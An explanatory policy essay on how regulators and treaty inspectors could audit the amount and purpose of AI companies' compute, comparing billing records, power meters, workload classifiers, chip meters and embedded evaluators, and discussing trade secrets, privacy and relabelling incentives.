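The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as verifiable now or in the near future. That seems right for the amount but optimistic for the allocation. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 ways of checking computing hardware and finds that the rules in Europe, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

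Cloud companies' billing records are the most useful check available today, and the companies already collect them to send invoices and detect fraud. A provider could warn a regulator when a customer's chip-hours approached a set level. But each provider's records cover only that provider, leave out chips the developer owns, and don't show what the chips were used for. A cloud company could confirm a large part of Anthropic's total, but not how much of it went to research.

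Software can recognise some kinds of work from power use, network traffic and the activity of each chip. In tests on data from an MIT supercomputer, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari considers this method ready for use where the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who doesn't. The method distinguishes training from other computing, whereas a limit on research would need to distinguish a model answering a customer from the same model generating attempts for reinforcement learning, two uses that are much more alike.

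Meters built into chips would be harder to dispute, but they would count operations without recording whom the operations were for. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, which would use up a licensed allowance as the chip worked and together take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. H100s already contain counters that track operations and memory use, but engineers built these for debugging, so they are easier to tamper with. Ansari reports estimates that proper meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, which puts them in the early 2030s at best.

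People inside the company can find out what the compute was for. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and have them monitor measures that include its compute allocation. They could read a project's code, interview the people who ran it and ask why a job was classified as safety work. But a few people can examine only a fraction of a large company's jobs. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

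| Check | What it can establish | When a regulator could use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours rented | Now | Purpose, and chips the developer owns |
| Power meters | Rough size of a facility's computing | Now | Can't separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Workload classifiers | Whether chips are training a model | Now, if the operator cooperates | Untested against evasion |
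| Embedded evaluators | What a project was for | Once companies admit them | Time and staff |
| Meters built into chips | Operations performed | Early 2030s at best | Purpose |

None of these checks covers both how much compute was used and what it was used for, so an audit would need several. Auditors could use billing records and power meters to check whether the ledger is complete, and evaluators could check whether its categories are right. Outside estimates add little. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below its middle estimate to 25% above, so it could expose only very large omissions.

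Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training*, rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing models while they run. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. A regulator can't necessarily rely on them, though, because Ansari finds that the ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. No mechanism is adequate when a highly capable state is running the model. This limit matters more for a treaty between governments than for a domestic law, where the state does the checking.

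The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Unweighted kappa was 0.53. If the second rater had scored all 20 and disagreed at the same rate, they would have put about six one step further from readiness, though not necessarily any of the fifteen. The evidence comes from four commercial providers, so the ratings are a poor guide to people running downloaded models on their own machines.

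Treaty proposals rely more on physical inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and three include rerunning declared workloads to check that they produce the declared result. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known facilities, if necessary by switching them off. Finding hidden facilities is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million less clearly accounted for.

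*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty signed today to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres. Better tools would let them reopen for permitted work.

### One training run compared with a whole company

Auditing a final training run is much easier than auditing research, because the auditor has one model to examine and two sets of records that should agree. The model's size and the number of training tokens give the operations the run needed, and the chip-hours give the most operations the hardware could have performed. For the larger Olmo 3 model, these figures imply that the chips ran at 28% of their rated speed, which is plausible. A result of 200% would have shown an error in the records. Research has no equivalent check, because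 nobody can say in advance how many operations a month of experiments should take.

A threshold also tolerates larger errors than a cap on research's share of compute. The EU lets developers estimate their training compute to within 30%, and an error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. The same relative margin on a 20% research cap would allow research to use up to 26% of compute.

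Final training runs are easier to audit, but they accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024. Auditing them would also run into some of the classification problems in the table above, such as whether synthetic data counts.

Financial auditors already check how companies classify spending, but no accounting standard appears to define research compute. ASC 730, the American standard on research and development costs, covers research generally but excludes routine work to improve an existing product, so a company might be able to book further training of a released model under another heading. Dean and Larsen's ledger would count that training as capabilities research. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to a working definition because it divides the compute bill between research and development and other costs, though Downing still had to estimate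 how much was spent on serving customers. The categories exist to show investors where the money goes, so they don't separate safety work from capabilities work, or a final run from an experiment.

### Trade secrets, privacy and relabelling

A log detailed enough to audit would be valuable to a competitor. It would contain the company's code and the names of its datasets, and would show which experiments led to which models. Even the published shares might reveal that a large training run had begun, if research compute suddenly rose. Embedded evaluators reduce the problem because the log stays inside the company. But the public then has to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence, as it did when Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. For published safety research, the AI Futures Project would let researchers ask outside auditors to approve redactions case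 by case, and the auditors would have to make sure that any gains in capability were still published.

Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't keep their text. For these conversations, Dean and Larsen's log records details such as the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not the transcripts. An auditor could see that an account had used 50 million tokens, but not what it had used them for. Keeping the text would make the audit stronger, but it would break a promise to customers and create a store of sensitive material that someone could steal. This problem hardly arises in audits of training runs, which involve no live customers.

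Any limit also gives companies a reason to classify work in the least restricted category. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception. A manager whose project is on the border between safety and capabilities will tend to see it as safety if that brings more chips, and a hundred such decisions could move a company's figures by several points. They propose counting all mixed research as capabilities research, which makes such misclassification harder. Because the limit creates the incentive, a company's disclosures may be more accurate before a cap depends on them.

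*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. Checking a model's safety is a different job from checking a compute ledger, but the same auditors could do both if their contracts gave them access to the logs. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. Methods for checking the ledger should stay useful longer than safety tests, because counting chip-hours works the same way however capable the model is. Methods for classifying that compute will need updating, since auditors will have to keep learning what new kinds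 of research are for.
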